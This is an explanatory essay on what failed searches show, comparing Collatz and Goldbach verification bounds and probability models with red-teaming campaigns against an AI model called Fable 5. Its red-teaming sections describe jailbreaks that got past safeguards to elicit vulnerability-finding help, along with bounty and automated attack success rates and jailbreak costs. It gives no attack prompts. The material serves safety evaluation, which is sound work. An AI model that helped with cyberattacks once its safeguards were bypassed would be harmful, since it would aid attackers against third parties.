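# What a failed search for counterexamples shows, in mathematics and in the red-teaming of AI models

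## Null results in mathematics and in AI testing

A search has a null result when it fails to find its target. Mathematicians publish null results when they search for a counterexample (a single case that makes a general claim false) and find none. AI developers publish null results when testers try to break a model's safeguards and fail. *Improved verification limit for the convergence of the Collatz conjecture* (Barina, 2025) reports that computers have checked the conjecture, an unproved claim about whole numbers, for every starting number up to about 2^71 and found no exception. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that testers had attacked its language model Fable 5 for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the model's safeguards across a wide range of forbidden requests.

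Neither announcement proves that there is nothing to find. The value of each depends on the question being asked and on how likely the search was to find something if it existed.

### The Collatz rule

Suppose a sequence starts with any positive whole number. If a number in the sequence is even, the next number is half of it. If it is odd, the next number is three times it plus one. The conjecture, which mathematicians generally attribute to Lothar Collatz, is that every such sequence eventually reaches 1 and then repeats 4, 2, 1 forever. For example, the sequence from 6 runs 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

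The length of the trip is hard to guess from the starting number. From 26 it takes 10 steps to reach 1, and from 28 it takes 18. From 27 it takes 111. That sequence opens 27, 82, 41, 124, 62, 31, 94, climbs in fits and starts to 9,232, and only then falls away. (Step counts depend on how one writes the rule. Tripling an odd number and adding one always gives an even number, so many authors fold the halving that must follow into the same step. On that count 27 needs 70 steps and peaks at 4,616. Lagarias (2010), in *The 3x + 1 Problem*, sets out both forms, and the conjecture is the same either way.)

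A counterexample would be a starting number that never reaches 1, either because it enters some other loop or because it grows without limit. A computer can confirm a loop when a number repeats, but it can't confirm unlimited growth, because a run shows only that the sequence has not come down yet. Long climbs are normal. Lagarias gives the example of starting numbers of the form 2^m − 1, which rise m times in a row to 3^m − 1 under the folded version of the rule. With m = 5, 31 rises to 242, and a large enough m makes the sequence climb any chosen distance above its starting point. A counterexample that grows without limit would therefore need a proof in addition to the computer run that drew attention to it.

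Nobody has proved the Collatz conjecture, but people continue to check numbers for counterexamples. In February 2026, *An improved algorithm for checking the Collatz Conjecture for all n&lt;2^N* still described a proof as apparently out of reach of current techniques.

### Red-teaming and jailbreaks

A capable language model can help with dangerous tasks as well as harmless ones, so developers add safeguards. They train the model to decline dangerous requests, and they use classifiers, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes as smaller AI systems that detect and block potentially harmful requests or answers. Red-teaming means trying to make a model fail so that the developer can find and fix the failures. The attackers may be the developer's own staff, government specialists, outside firms, members of the public working for a reward, or other programs.

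A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Many jailbreaks unblock only one specific behaviour. A universal jailbreak is more worrying because whoever has it does not need a new one for every forbidden request. In the Fable 5 campaign, the forbidden requests concerned cyberattacks, so Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* defines a universal jailbreak as a method that unblocks a wide range of cyber capabilities.

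Whether a jailbreak is universal is partly a judgement, because the definition depends on the word "wide". In a later draft framework for grading jailbreaks, Anthropic treats breadth as a matter of degree and scores it separately from how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. The Collatz conjecture doesn't require this kind of judgement, since a starting number either reaches 1 or doesn't.

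The difference between narrow and universal jailbreaks mattered within days of Anthropic releasing Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days after the release, the US government ordered the company to cut off access for foreign nationals. The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got the model to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everybody. It objected that the bypass was narrow, and its later tests confirmed that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. On 30 June, as the government lifted the order, Anthropic repeated that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak. The existence of a narrow jailbreak did not contradict the failure of a long search to find a universal one.

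Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. This makes the comparison with Collatz slightly weaker, because the Collatz rule never changes and a check from the 1990s is still valid. Fable 5 changed slightly between the testers' attacks before launch and its return on 1 July, so their work is direct evidence about the older safeguards and only indirect evidence about the newer ones.

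### Existence, rate and effort

People ask at least three things of a null result, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing.

One question is whether any failure exists. The Collatz conjecture is just the statement that none does. A single counterexample would disprove it and would imply infinitely many others, because doubling a counterexample gives an even number, which the next step halves back to the counterexample. Checking numbers one at a time can never prove the conjecture, because there are always larger numbers left to check.

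Another question is how often failures occur. It has no answer until somebody states a distribution, which specifies where the inputs come from and how likely each one is. The failure rate is then the probability that an input drawn from that distribution produces a failure. For a starting number drawn at random from those below 2^71, the Collatz failure rate is zero, because Barina's project has checked them all. That check doesn't help with a random billion-digit number, since 2^71 has only 22 digits. The only practical approach at that size is sampling, and Elsenhans's *Numerical verification of the Collatz conjecture for billion digit random numbers* reports an algorithm that can handle such numbers on a standard PC. If every number in a decent sample comes down to 1, failures are probably not common among billion-digit numbers, though there could still be many of them.

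The last is effort, meaning how much time, money or skill it takes to find the easiest failure. A defender worried about deliberate misuse cares about this more than about the rate, because an attacker does not draw inputs at random and needs only one that works. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions to find what an attacker would have to pay to reliably jailbreak each one into assisting with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be reliably jailbroken for under $300. FAR.AI could not reliably jailbreak Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so its result for those two is a minimum price, and only for the kinds of attack it tried.

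Fable 5 is a good case for seeing how the answers differ, because it has been tested in several ways. SC Media reports on a public bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for the failures they find. Participants made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreak, but they did find two jailbreaks that worked on specific tasks.

The two narrow jailbreaks found for Fable 5 prove that such jailbreaks exist, and finding more would not make the proof more conclusive. Whether a universal jailbreak exists remained an open question.

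Fable 5's failure rate depends heavily on the test, so a figure means little unless it comes with a description of the inputs. The bounty's two finds in 100,000 attempts give a rate of 0.002%. SC Media also reports that Anthropic's internal automated attacks on the same model succeeded 5.4% of the time, which is 2,700 times the bounty's rate (the figure for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, was 56.6%). The bounty's attempts averaged 36 seconds each, so most of them must have been quick tries, whereas the automated attacks ran across 400 turns of conversation. The automated tasks were also mostly simple, by Anthropic's account, sometimes no more than encrypting files on a remote server. On more complex and realistic tasks, the company had not yet seen a successful jailbreak of its production system.

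Participants in the bounty spent an average of roughly 500 hours for each narrow jailbreak found. Their skill is unknown, so this average may be a poor guide to how long a good specialist would need. The US government knew of Amazon's bypass within three days of launch, although Anthropic classes that bypass as minor.

Anthropic's claims are mostly about how much effort a jailbreak takes. Its stated aim was to make universal jailbreaks very hard to produce. It suspects that no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant, and thinks someone will probably find universal jailbreaks eventually. It therefore rejects the inference from "no universal jailbreak found" to "no universal jailbreak exists."

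### How far a null result should move a belief

There is a simple rule for how much a failed search should change anyone's mind, and it is the same rule for numbers and for models. Suppose that, if a failure exists, the search would find it with probability d. Then the search comes up empty with probability 1 − d if a failure exists. If no failure exists, it comes up empty with probability 1 (assuming it raises no false alarms, which is reasonable where people can recheck whatever they find). The likelihood ratio, which is how probable the result is under one hypothesis divided by how probable it is under the other, is therefore (1 − d)/1. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence,

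odds that a failure exists, after the search = odds before the search × (1 − d).

Before the search, the odds that a failure exists are even, 1 to 1. If d = 0.9, a search that finds nothing lowers the odds to 0.1 to 1, and the probability that a failure exists falls from 50% to about 9%. If d = 0.01, the odds fall only to 0.99 to 1, and the probability to 49.7%. The same null result is therefore good evidence in the first case and nearly worthless in the second.

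The starting point matters too:

| Probability that a failure exists, before the search | After a null result with d = 0.9 | After a null result with d = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.99% |
| 50% | 9.1% | 49.7% |
| 99% | 90.8% | 98.99% |

Anyone who shares Anthropic's expectation that universal jailbreaks will eventually be found starts nearer the bottom of the table than the top. From there, even a very good search that finds nothing leaves it likely that one exists. This is one reason a red-teaming campaign should usually test a more specific hypothesis than existence. One such hypothesis is that there is a universal jailbreak that a skilled team would usually find within 100 hours. If skilled teams have spent thousands of hours and found nothing, d for that hypothesis is high and the odds on it should fall a long way. If the hypothesis is instead that there is one that takes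 100,000 hours to find, d is low and the odds barely move. So d depends on both the search and the hypothesis, and the same campaign can be strong evidence against jailbreaks that are quick to find but almost no evidence against those that take far longer.

Collatz works the same way. A correct check up to 2^71 would find any counterexample below 2^71 but none above it. For the claim that there is a counterexample below 2^71, d is therefore as close to 1 as the reliability of the computers and code allows. For the claim that there is a counterexample somewhere, d is the probability that the smallest one, if any exists, is below 2^71. People who agree on every detail of the computation can still disagree about this probability, and therefore about how much the check shows. Someone who thinks false conjectures nearly always fail early will put it high, while someone who sees no reason for the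 smallest counterexample to have 20 digits rather than 20 million will put it very low.

The size of a search therefore shows little by itself. Even 2^71 cases are a vanishing share of the whole numbers. Each further null result lowers the odds that a failure exists, but d must now be the chance of finding a failure that all the earlier searches missed. If 69 searches each had a fresh 1% chance, together they would halve the odds, but if all 69 tried the same things in the same way, the last 68 would add almost nothing. Similarly, ten thousand hours of red-teaming by people who share a blind spot may reveal little more than the first thousand.

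What a failed search shows therefore depends on d, which the two fields estimate differently. Mathematicians have to rely on probability models of where a counterexample would fall, and on the record of other conjectures that survived long searches and then proved false, because they can't plant a counterexample among the whole numbers to test the search. AI testers can build a model with a known failure, give it to a red team that doesn't know what the failure is, and count how often the team finds it. But they can't easily know whether the planted failure is as hard to find as the ones nobody planted.

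## Checking every case up to a bound: Collatz and Goldbach

A conjecture's verification bound is the number up to which someone has checked every case. For Collatz, the bound rose from about 2^25 in 1973 to 2^71, or roughly 2.4 × 10^21, in January 2025. A computer that followed a billion starting numbers per second all the way to 1 would need about 75,000 years to reach that bound, so most of the ingenuity goes into finding ways to avoid following every number to 1.

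### How the Collatz check works

The program takes the starting numbers in increasing order and stops following each sequence as soon as it drops below its starting number. From 7, the sequence runs 11, 17, 26, 13, 20, 10, 5 (tripling, adding one and halving count as a single step from here on, unless stated otherwise). The program can stop at 5 because it has already checked 5.

This stopping rule makes it possible to discard whole classes of numbers without running them. Even numbers halve on the first step. A number of the form 4k + 1 becomes 6k + 2 and then 3k + 1, which is smaller than the start. That leaves one number in four. The last few binary digits of a number determine its first few steps, so longer endings can rule out more classes. Every number of the form 32h + 11 reaches 27h + 10 after five steps and can be discarded, while 32h + 27 reaches 81h + 71, which is larger than the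 start, and must be kept. According to Elsenhans, only numbers with remainder 7, 15, 27 or 31 on division by 32 remain, and using the last 30 binary digits leaves 1.19% of the classes. Barina stores the remaining classes in a table that covers the last 34 binary digits on ordinary processors and the last 24 on graphics cards.

A search can also skip any number that a smaller number leads to. Since 2j + 1 goes to 3j + 2 in one step, every number that leaves remainder 2 after division by 3 is on the path of a smaller number (7 leads to 11, for example). Barina extends this to remainders after division by 9, which removes 44% of starting numbers.

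When the program runs the survivors, it can take several steps at once. A number whose binary form ends in exactly k ones can be written as a·2^k − 1, and it rises k times in a row to a·3^k − 1. So the program counts those final ones, looks up 3^k in a small table and does k steps with one multiplication. It handles runs of halvings similarly. Some other programs store the effect of every possible string of k final binary digits and use these tables to jump k steps at a time.

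Barina split the range into blocks of 2^40 (about 1.1 trillion) numbers. A server at Brno University of Technology distributed the blocks, lowest first, to thousands of processors and graphics cards on European supercomputers. The first program needed 5,644 seconds per block on an ordinary processor, and the best one needs 4.2 seconds on a graphics card, which Barina reports as a 1,335-fold speed-up. Better methods made the program about 26 times faster on the same processor, and moving to the graphics card made it a further 52 times faster. The whole project still used 12,395 years of processor time and 159 years of graphics-card time.

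It also found four new path records between 2^68 and 2^71, the largest of which is 2,358,909,599,867,980,429,759. A path record is a starting number whose sequence climbs higher than the sequence from any smaller starting number. Barina's results list five, but the first lies below 2^68, a bound the project had passed in 2020.

Barina's project web page, *Convergence verification of the Collatz problem*, gave the bound on 7 November 2026 as 2075 × 2^60, or about 2^71.02. Progress has slowed a lot. The last quarter of the way to 2^71 took just over 14 months, but the bound has risen only 1.3% in the nearly 22 months since then.

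A better algorithm may matter more than extra hardware. The algorithm in Vigleik Angeltveit's *An improved algorithm for checking the Collatz Conjecture for all n&lt;2^N* builds numbers one binary digit at a time, starting from the last, and abandons a branch once every number on it must fall below its starting value or join the path of a smaller number. The share of numbers that must be run individually shrinks as the range grows. It was about 0.07% up to 2^40, and Angeltveit expects less than 0.02% up to 2^72. One mid-range graphics card checked every number up to 2^60 in 24.4 hours, about 50 times faster than Barina's rate on a comparable card. Angeltveit estimates that resources like Barina's could now reach 2^77.

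### How a faulty check could go unnoticed

If an error in the code or the machines makes a program miss a counterexample, the output won't show it, so such errors are hard to detect.

The Goldbach conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *A Lock-Free, GPU-Resident Architecture for the Verification of Goldbach's Conjecture*, first reported that a check to 10^13 had found no exception, then had to correct the report because parallel parts of the program had been overwriting each other's work in memory. In tests of the faulty component, an average of 2.73% of composite numbers stayed marked as prime, so the program could accept a sum in which one number wasn't prime. A correspondent found the fault by reading the published code. A separate fault could make the program skip over 200 million numbers in a segment of 4.5 billion and still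 print its success message, although only at a setting that none of the reported runs used. Llorente-Saguer comments that a run with such a fault "looks exactly like a correct one". The corrected program repeated the check to 10^13 and again found no exception.

Barina's server keeps a checksum for each block, a total computed from the run lengths in the calculation. A machine that skipped part of its block would be unlikely to return the right total, and anyone who repeats the block can check it. The server also records the highest value in each block and how often a value exceeded 128 bits. Overflow is a danger because a number that loses its leading digits can appear to have fallen. On ordinary processors, the program passes values over 128 bits to a slower library that handles numbers of any length.

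Independent repetition is better evidence than a checksum, but less of it has been done. Tomás Oliveira e Silva, who had earlier raised the bound to 5 × 2^60, ran every interval twice. Even so, *Computational verification of the 3x+1 conjecture* describes the conjecture as only "probably true" up to that limit, to allow for machine errors. A volunteer project, yoyo@home, later checked each number twice up to 87 × 2^60. Barina's survey of earlier work lists no check by anyone else that went further, so about 96% of the range to 2^71 has been checked only by Barina's project.

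Angeltveit's program provides some cross-checking, since it found every known path record below 2^60 by a different method. It also can't easily start partway up the number line, which makes it inconvenient for extending Barina's bound but means that a run to 2^72 would recheck Barina's entire range.

### Testing numbers far beyond the bound

Elsenhans tested 400 random numbers of a billion digits each, and all of them reached 1. Each took a little over an hour. The largest number tested had 20 billion digits and also reached 1, which took about 28 hours and 70 gigabytes of memory.

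These runs can't use the stopping rule. When a billion-digit number falls below its start, the result is another enormous number that nobody has checked, so the program has to continue to 1, which takes about 16 billion steps on average. Elsenhans makes this feasible by combining a huge number of steps into one formula, like the one that takes 32h + 11 to 27h + 10.

A complete check shows that the smallest counterexample, if there is one, lies above the bound, and the proofs below depend on this. Scattered tests don't show it, even when they reach numbers far larger than Barina's, because they can miss a counterexample right next to a tested number. The same limit applies to *New Experimental Results Concerning the Goldbach Conjecture*, in which Deshouillers, te Riele and Saouter tested Goldbach's conjecture in scattered intervals up to about 10^300.

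### The Goldbach check

The complete check of Goldbach's conjecture stops at a much lower bound. Oliveira e Silva, Herzog and Pardi (2014), in *Empirical verification of the even Goldbach conjecture and computation of prime gaps*, confirmed the conjecture for every even number up to 4 × 10^18, and in September 2026 Llorente-Saguer still gave this as the peer-reviewed record.

The Goldbach search has no equivalent of the stopping rule, since a pair of primes for one even number doesn't supply a pair for the next. The program lists the primes in an interval by crossing out multiples, then looks for the smallest prime that leaves another prime when subtracted from each even number. For 100 it is 3, because 97 is prime. A small prime nearly always works. According to the project's page, *Goldbach conjecture verification*, the largest prime needed anywhere in the range was 9,781, for the number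 3,325,581,707,333,960,528.

The computation took about 782 years of processor time. The team recorded how many primes each interval of 10^12 contained, which provides a check on the step that failed in Llorente-Saguer's program. They also reran about 15% of the intervals, including all those up to 4 × 10^17.

### What a finished check proves

A correct check rules out every counterexample up to the bound, and with some extra mathematics it can prove things about larger numbers too.

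Suppose the Collatz rule has a second loop, with K odd members and L even ones. All of them must lie above the verification bound, because every number below it goes to 1. One trip round the loop multiplies an even member by 1/2 and an odd member n by (3 + 1/n)/2. The trip ends where it began, so all these factors multiply to 1, and therefore

2^(K+L) = the product of (3 + 1/n) over all the odd members n.

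If every n is above 2^71, each factor on the right is only just above 3, so 2^(K+L) must be very slightly larger than 3^K. Taking logarithms shows that (K + L)/K must exceed log 3/log 2, which is 1.58496..., by less than about 2 × 10^−22. Fractions with small denominators don't get that close, so K must be enormous for any such loop. For example, 8/5 exceeds log 3/log 2 by 0.015, 65/41 by 0.0004 and 485/306 by 0.000005.

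Hercher (2023), in *There are no Collatz m-Cycles with m ≤ 91*, strengthened the argument by showing that the odd members can't all be just above the bound. With this change, a check up to 3 × 2^69 is enough to show that a loop must have more than 137.5 billion odd members. Barina says such a loop must have at least 355,504,839,929 steps if tripling and halving are counted separately, or 217,976,794,617 if each tripling and the halving after it count as one step. Hercher also proved that any such loop must contain at least 92 separate climbs.

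The minimum length rises in jumps, because fractions that come unusually close are rare. Eric Roosendaal's *The 3x+1 cycles page* uses an older theorem to show that a check up to 1,927 rules out loops shorter than 62 steps, and that the minimum does not rise again until the check reaches 7,360. Likewise, the minimum did not rise as Barina's project extended its check from 3 × 2^69, which it passed in November 2023, to 2^71. Angeltveit calculates that a check to 2^75 would raise it to about 2.3 trillion steps. The argument applies only to loops, so it does not rule out a sequence that grows without limit.

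A finite check can also complete a proof. Helfgott (2013), in *The ternary Goldbach conjecture is true*, proved that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. Mathematicians had known since the 1930s that this holds for all sufficiently large odd numbers, but as late as 2002 the best threshold was around 10^1346, far too high for a computer to check every case below it. Helfgott lowered the threshold to 10^27, which left few enough cases for a computer to check.

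Nobody could check those one at a time either, so Helfgott and Platt (2013), in *Numerical Verification of the Ternary Goldbach Conjecture up to 8.875e30*, built a list of primes in which neighbouring primes are never more than 4 × 10^18 apart. For an odd number n, take a prime p from the list a little below n. Then n − p is an even number within the range that Oliveira e Silva and colleagues had checked, so it is the sum of two primes, and n is the sum of three. This extends the result to 8.875 × 10^30, well past Helfgott's threshold.

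An error in the even check could therefore undermine a proof about all odd numbers. The risk is smaller than it looks, because the ladder only has to reach 10^27, and one with primes at most 4 × 10^17 apart would rely only on the part of the even check that the team ran twice. Such a ladder would need a few billion primes, compared with more than two trillion in Helfgott and Platt's.

### The numbers beyond the bound

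No theorem like Helfgott's covers every even number above a threshold a computer can reach. Until someone proves one, the check proves the even Goldbach conjecture only for the numbers in its range. Herman te Riele, who had worked on such computations, made this point about an earlier check to 4 × 10^14 in Science News' *Prime conjecture verified to new heights*.

The Collatz check does settle infinitely many larger numbers, but trivially, since a checked number multiplied by any power of 2 halves back to that checked number. Because of the check, the conjecture is now equivalent to the claim that every sequence eventually drops below 2^71.

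Hercher cites a theorem that comes close to that claim. The mathematician Terence Tao proved that, for any limit that grows towards infinity with the starting number, however slowly, almost every sequence falls to that limit or below. But 2^71 is a fixed limit, and "almost every" allows exceptions. Probability models give separate reasons to expect no counterexample above the bound. The check itself gives no way to deduce that the sequence for an arbitrary larger number ever comes down.

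## Probability models that predict where counterexamples should lie

Mathematicians trust the null results for the Goldbach and Collatz conjectures far more than the number of checked cases alone would justify. Much of that trust comes from probability models of how a counterexample would arise. These models treat something fully determined, such as the list of primes, as if it were random, and so assign each unchecked case a probability of being a counterexample.

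### Goldbach with random primes

Near a large number n, about one whole number in every log n is prime, where log is the natural logarithm. In 1936 Harald Cramér turned this proportion into a probability. In his model, as Montgomery and Soundararajan define it in *Primes in short intervals*, each whole number n from 3 upwards is "prime" with probability 1/log n, independently of the others.

An even number n splits into pairs m and n − m, with m running up to n/2. Both members of a pair are prime with probability 1/(log m × log(n − m)). For nearly all the pairs this is close to 1/(log n)², so the expected number of ways to write n as a sum of two primes is about

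n / (2 (log n)²).

At 4 × 10^18, where the complete check stopped, log n is 42.8 and the formula gives about 1.1 × 10^15 ways to write n as a sum of two primes. The conjecture fails at n only if none of the pairs that add up to n consists of two primes. When many independent events each have a small probability, and the expected number that happen is E, the probability that none happens is about e^−E. Here, that probability written as a decimal has roughly 470 trillion zeros after the point before the first nonzero digit. Infinitely many even numbers lie above the bound, but the probability falls so quickly that the sum over all of them is only about 2,000 times the first term, which removes three or four of the zeros.

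The same formula gives 2.4 ways at n = 100 and a 9% chance of failure. At 1,000 the chance is about 1 in 36,000, and at 10,000 it is below 1 in 10^25. So almost all the risk was among numbers small enough to check by hand. If the model is right, the long computer searches since then have removed almost no risk. They are mainly useful as a test of the model.

The model needs testing because it is wrong in places. *A heuristic study of the distribution of primes in short and not-so-short intervals* (2018) gives a standard objection: the model allows x and x + 1 both to be prime, though one of them is always even. Worse, the calculation above works equally well for odd n, and would show that every large odd number is a sum of two primes. In fact, an odd number is a sum of two primes only if it is 2 more than a prime, which rules out 11, 17, 23 and most other odd numbers.

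Accounting for small divisors fixes this. For even n, only odd m are worth trying. This halves the number of pairs but doubles each member's chance of being prime, so the expected number of prime pairs doubles. Divisibility by 3 also affects the count. If n is a multiple of 3, neither m nor n − m is divisible by 3 for two-thirds of the values of m; otherwise, this holds for only one-third. Hardy and Littlewood worked out the correction for all primes in the 1920s. For even n it multiplies Cramér's count by at least 1.32, so the estimates above were too pessimistic.

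At n = 1,000,000, adding up the probabilities pair by pair gives about 3,080 ways without the correction and 5,420 with it. The true count is 5,402.

The even numbers that needed the largest primes give another test of the model. In the search to 4 × 10^18, the smallest prime that could be subtracted from an even number to leave another prime was never larger than 9,781. Near the top of that range, for the least favourable even numbers, subtracting a small odd prime leaves another prime about 3% of the time. There are 1,229 primes below 10,000, and the probability of 1,200 failures in a row is about 5 in 10^17. The range contains 2 × 10^18 even numbers, so a record near 10,000 is about what the corrected model predicts. This test is useful because it checks the model on very rare events, and a Goldbach exception would be far rarer.

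None of this is a proof, and even much weaker statements have been hard to prove. One version of Goldbach replaces the primes with numbers that have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats, such as 8 = 2 × 2 × 2. About half of all numbers are of this kind, and a coin-flip model predicts about 5 × 10^17 ways to write an even number at the bound as a sum of two of them. In 2024 Alexander Mangerel proved this version only for sufficiently large even numbers, assuming the generalised Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra removed both restrictions in September 2026, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026), but Goldbach's own conjecture stayed open.

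### Primes in short intervals

Small divisors also cause a subtler error in Cramér's model. The model predicts that an interval of length y just above x almost certainly contains about y/log x primes, provided y is much larger than (log x)². Soundararajan recalls in *The distribution of prime numbers* that mathematicians widely believed this of the real primes until the mid-1980s, when Helmut Maier proved it false. For any power A above 1, there are arbitrarily large x for which the interval from x to x + (log x)^A contains at least some fixed percentage more primes than predicted, and others for which it contains at least that percentage fewer.

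Maier's proof arranges numbers in a grid. Each row is a short run of numbers starting just after a multiple of P, the product of all the primes up to some limit, so all the numbers in a column leave the same remainder on division by P. If that remainder shares a factor with P, the column has essentially no primes, while the other columns have roughly equal numbers of them. The total therefore depends on how many columns have remainders that share no factor with P. For suitable row lengths, the total is a fixed percentage above or below what the average density of primes would give, so some rows must have a surplus or a shortage. Cramér's random primes don't show this effect because they spread evenly over all remainders, as Banks, Ford and Tao explain in *Large prime gaps and probabilistic models* (2019).

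*Faster enumeration of primes* (2026) describes the deviations that Maier constructed as extremely small, and uses a version of the model that Granville and Lumley corrected for small primes. Cramér's original model does better over longer intervals. *Small scale distribution of linear patterns of primes* (2023) notes that the Riemann hypothesis implies that the model's prime counts are right for intervals somewhat longer than the square root of x. But Montgomery and Soundararajan give evidence that, for intervals about as long as the square root of x, the variance of the prime count is half what the model predicts.

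An error like the one Maier found matters a great deal for questions such as how large the gaps between primes can get. It matters much less for Goldbach's conjecture, which fails only if some even number above 2 can't be written as a sum of two primes at all. A shortage of a few percent would still leave about 10^15 ways to write a number near the bound.

### The downward drift in Collatz sequences

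The Collatz model follows the odd members of a sequence. One tripling and at least one halving separate each odd member from the next. Half of all odd n need one halving, a quarter need two, an eighth need three, and so on, so the average number of halvings is 1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + ... = 2. Each odd member is therefore typically about 3/4 of the one before. From 7, the odd members are 7, 11, 17, 13, 5 and 1, with 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4 halvings between them.

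The 3/4 is a geometric average, which is the relevant kind because the factors multiply. The factor is 3/2 half the time, 3/4 a quarter of the time, and so on, so its ordinary average is exactly 1. Most sequences shrink, but a few grow enough to keep the average size constant.

If we again count each tripling and the halving that follows it as one step, each step multiplies the number by about 3/2 or 1/2, with equal probability. A typical n should then reach 1 in about 6.95 log n steps.

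Kontorovich and Lagarias (2009), in *Stochastic Models for the 3x+1 and 5x+1 Problems*, credit Terras and Everett with proving that each of the 2^k possible patterns of odd and even over the first k steps of the 3x+1 process occurs exactly once among the starting numbers from 1 to 2^k. With k = 2, for example, 1 gives odd-even, 2 gives even-odd, 3 gives odd-odd and 4 gives even-even. So for a random starting number in that range, the pattern over the first k steps is distributed exactly like k fair coin flips. But a typical number of that size needs about 4.8k steps to reach 1. The theorem covers roughly the first fifth of those steps, by which time a typical n has fallen to about n^0.79, and treating the remaining steps as coin flips is an assumption.

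### What Lagarias and Weiss predicted

In 1992 Lagarias and Weiss studied a model in which every starting number gets its own independent series of coin flips. The model predicts the extremes as well as the average.

The prediction for record peaks follows from the ordinary average of 1, which makes each sequence behave like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with 1 has at most a 1/M chance of ever holding M. Similarly, a sequence that starts at n has roughly a 1/n chance of reaching n². There are about n starting numbers of that size, so about one of them should reach n². The chance of reaching n^2.1 is about 1/n^1.1, which shrinks faster than the number of starting numbers grows. Record peaks should therefore stay close to n².

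*Computational verification of the 3x+1 conjecture* reports that the record peaks for starting numbers n up to about 5.8 × 10^18 are always close to n² and only occasionally above it. Kontorovich and Lagarias list seven record-holders whose peaks exceed n². The largest excess is for 27, which peaks at 4,616, or about 27^2.56. The other six peaks are between n^2.004 and n^2.10.

For the longest trips, the model predicts that only finitely many numbers need more than c log n steps for any c above 41.68, and that infinitely many come close to that limit. Kontorovich and Lagarias compare this with the slowest numbers then known:

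| Starting number | Steps to reach 1 | Steps divided by log n |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 27 | 70 | 21.2 |
| 837,799 | 329 | 24.1 |
| 63,728,127 | 592 | 32.9 |
| 100,759,293,214,567 | 1,134 | 35.2 |
| 7,219,136,416,377,236,271,195 | 1,848 | 36.7 |

The ratio gives weaker support than the peaks do. It has stayed below 41.68 but is still rising, and data like these could hardly distinguish a limit of 41.68 from one of 40 or 45.

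The assumption of independence is also false. For instance, the sequences from 8n + 4 and 8n + 5 always merge after three steps. Lagarias tested 100 consecutive numbers near 3.14 × 10^37, where the model predicts an average of about 600 steps, and found only four different step counts: 529, 659, 678 and 846. No model had yet explained this clustering. Testing a hundred neighbours therefore provides closer to four pieces of evidence than a hundred. Kontorovich and Lagarias still trust the constant 41.68, partly because another model, which works backwards from 1 and allows for merging, gives the same value.

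### What Tao proved

Tao (2019), in *Almost all orbits of the Collatz map attain almost bounded values*, proved part of what the drift suggests. The theorem, which Hercher cites, is that for any function f(N) that grows without limit, the smallest number in the sequence starting from N is below f(N) for almost all N.

"Almost all" here means that if each number N has weight 1/N, the share of the total weight up to x that belongs to numbers satisfying the claim tends to 1 as x grows.

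A share that tends to 1 leaves room for infinitely many exceptions, just as there are infinitely many powers of 10 even though their share tends to 0. Tao's theorem also allows counterexamples among the numbers that satisfy it. Suppose there were a second loop with smallest member 10^30, and a tenth of all numbers fell into it. Those numbers would all be counterexamples to the Collatz conjecture, but they would satisfy the theorem once f(N) passed 10^30.

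Replacing f(N) with a fixed limit would close that gap, but Tao thinks this is probably almost as hard as the full conjecture. The random model predicts that if a single sequence stayed above the limit forever, a positive share of all other sequences would merge with it and stay above the limit too.

ProofAtlas, a site where AI agents work on mathematics, credits Lech Mazur with a computer-checked proof, in a manuscript of September 2026, that a positive share of numbers reach 1 within 10.46 log n steps, counting each tripling and each halving as one step. This is close to the average of 10.43 log n that the random model predicts on the same count. Nobody has proved that the share is 100%.

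### Negative numbers and other rules

The drift argument applies equally to negative numbers, where the same rule has at least three loops, starting at −1, −5 and −17. The sequence from −5, for example, never reaches −1. The 3/4 is a reason to expect sequences to come down, but it can't be used to predict how many loops they end in.

A separate estimate deals with loops. Suppose a loop has S steps, K of them from odd numbers. Following it round once shows that each member equals a whole number divided by 2^S − 3^K, where the pattern of odd and even numbers determines the whole number. The loop exists only if the division leaves no remainder.

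| Loop | S | K | 2^S − 3^K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| −5, −7, −10 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| −17 and ten others | 11 | 7 | −139 |

Division by 1 or −1 never leaves a remainder, so three of these loops had to exist. The loop from −17 owed more to chance. There are 30 ways to arrange 7 odd and 4 even numbers in a ring, and if each has a 1 in 139 chance of giving an exact division, the expected number of loops is about 0.2.

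For long loops, the number of suitable patterns grows like 2^(0.95S) and the divisor grows roughly like 2^S, so the expected number of loops with S steps is around 2^(−0.05S). The verification bound rules out unknown loops of positive numbers shorter than about 218 billion steps, so the expected number still to be found is about 10^(−3.3 billion). As with Goldbach, chance counterexamples should be among small numbers, which people have already checked.

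If the rule multiplies by 5 instead of 3, the coin-flip theorem still holds, but sequences now tend to grow instead of shrink, with each odd term typically 5/4 of the previous one. The model predicts that almost every sequence grows forever and that only about x^0.65 of the numbers up to x ever reach 1. Computer experiments support this, but Lagarias noted in 2010 that nobody had proved that even one sequence grows forever, so none of the predicted counterexamples had been confirmed.

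John Conway found a deeper limit in 1972 by studying rules that sort whole numbers by their remainder after division by a fixed number and apply a different multiply-and-add formula to each class, as the Collatz rule does for odd and even numbers. Some of these rules can imitate any computer program. For one such rule, no algorithm can decide for every starting number whether its sequence ever reaches a power of 2. The Collatz conjecture is equivalent to the claim that every sequence under the Collatz rule reaches a power of 2.

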